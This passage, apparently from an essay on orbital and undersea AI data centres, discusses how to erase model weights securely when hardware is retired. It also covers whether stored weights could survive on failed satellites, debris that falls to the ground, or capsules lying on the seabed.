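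Some machines won't recover. In TechRadar's *‘The moment infrastructure moves to orbit, that assumption disappears’*, Kumar Sokka, who runs the building-security company Acre Security, estimates that a repair that takes four hours on the ground would take three to six months in orbit. He gives no data for this, and a sealed satellite may not be repairable at all. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider spare hardware the simplest answer to failed chips. An operator with spare capacity can also permanently switch off a suspicious module without proving that someone attacked it.

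### Erasing the weights at the end

Retirement is the last planned opportunity to remove the weights, and they have to be removed while the machine still works. The operator should erase the keys, overwrite the memory and wait for confirmation before starting a satellite's descent or cutting the power to a capsule. A satellite that has already failed can't carry out these commands. If storage modules failed at the 9% a year that Forethought assumes for computing, about 38% of them would have failed after five years, and each might still hold encrypted weights.

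NIST's guidelines on clearing storage media accept destroying the encryption key (*cryptographic erasure*) as a way to erase data only if the data was encrypted from the start and every copy of the key is gone. For a satellite, those copies include the backup in the key service and any copy in the test laboratory. Overwriting the drive as well is sensible but less reliable, because solid-state drives move data around to spread wear and may leave old copies in areas that ordinary commands can't reach.

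Confirming the erasure remotely is difficult because no message can prove that a secret no longer exists. A secure element can sign a statement that its key slot is empty. That statement is good evidence if the element works correctly, but it doesn't rule out a copy of the key elsewhere on the machine.

Perito and Tsudik proposed a stronger method in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, and the device returns a short code that it can calculate only from all the data. If the code is correct, the device had no room left for its old contents. They designed this method for very small devices. Filling 5.8 terabytes of GPU memory would take about eight minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second laser link, or nearly five days over a 1-gigabit-per-second radio with ten minutes of contact in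 every 90. The drives would have to be filled too. The method also assumes that the device gets no outside help, but an intruder might store the random data on a neighbouring satellite. It can't show whether anyone copied the weights off the device earlier.

### What survives on a dead machine

Ordinary working memory loses its contents soon after the power fails. Cold slows the loss, and researchers have read keys from chilled memory chips minutes after switching a computer off, but nobody is likely to reach a dead satellite that quickly. Drives and secure elements can keep data for years without power. The safest design therefore holds the key that decrypts the weights only in working memory, even though the satellite then needs a key sent from the ground after every restart.

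Re-entry destroys most hardware, but not reliably all of it. After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, searchers found a hard drive from one of its experiments, and a data-recovery company read about 99% of the contents. Columbia was far larger than an AI satellite and probably sheltered the drive for part of its fall, so this is weak evidence that a satellite's chips would survive. But pieces of small satellites do reach the ground. SpaceX confirmed that a 2.5-kilogram piece of aluminium found on a Canadian farm in 2024 came from a Starlink satellite. A thief could recover the weights only if the chip storing them survived, the thief found it before anyone else, and the thief had the decryption key.

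A dead capsule on the seabed is a more realistic target because its drives may be intact and a salvage ship can lift it whole. Its owner should raise it promptly. Dead satellites in high orbits or around the Sun would remain intact for much longer, but by the time anyone could collect one, the model on it would probably be obsolete.
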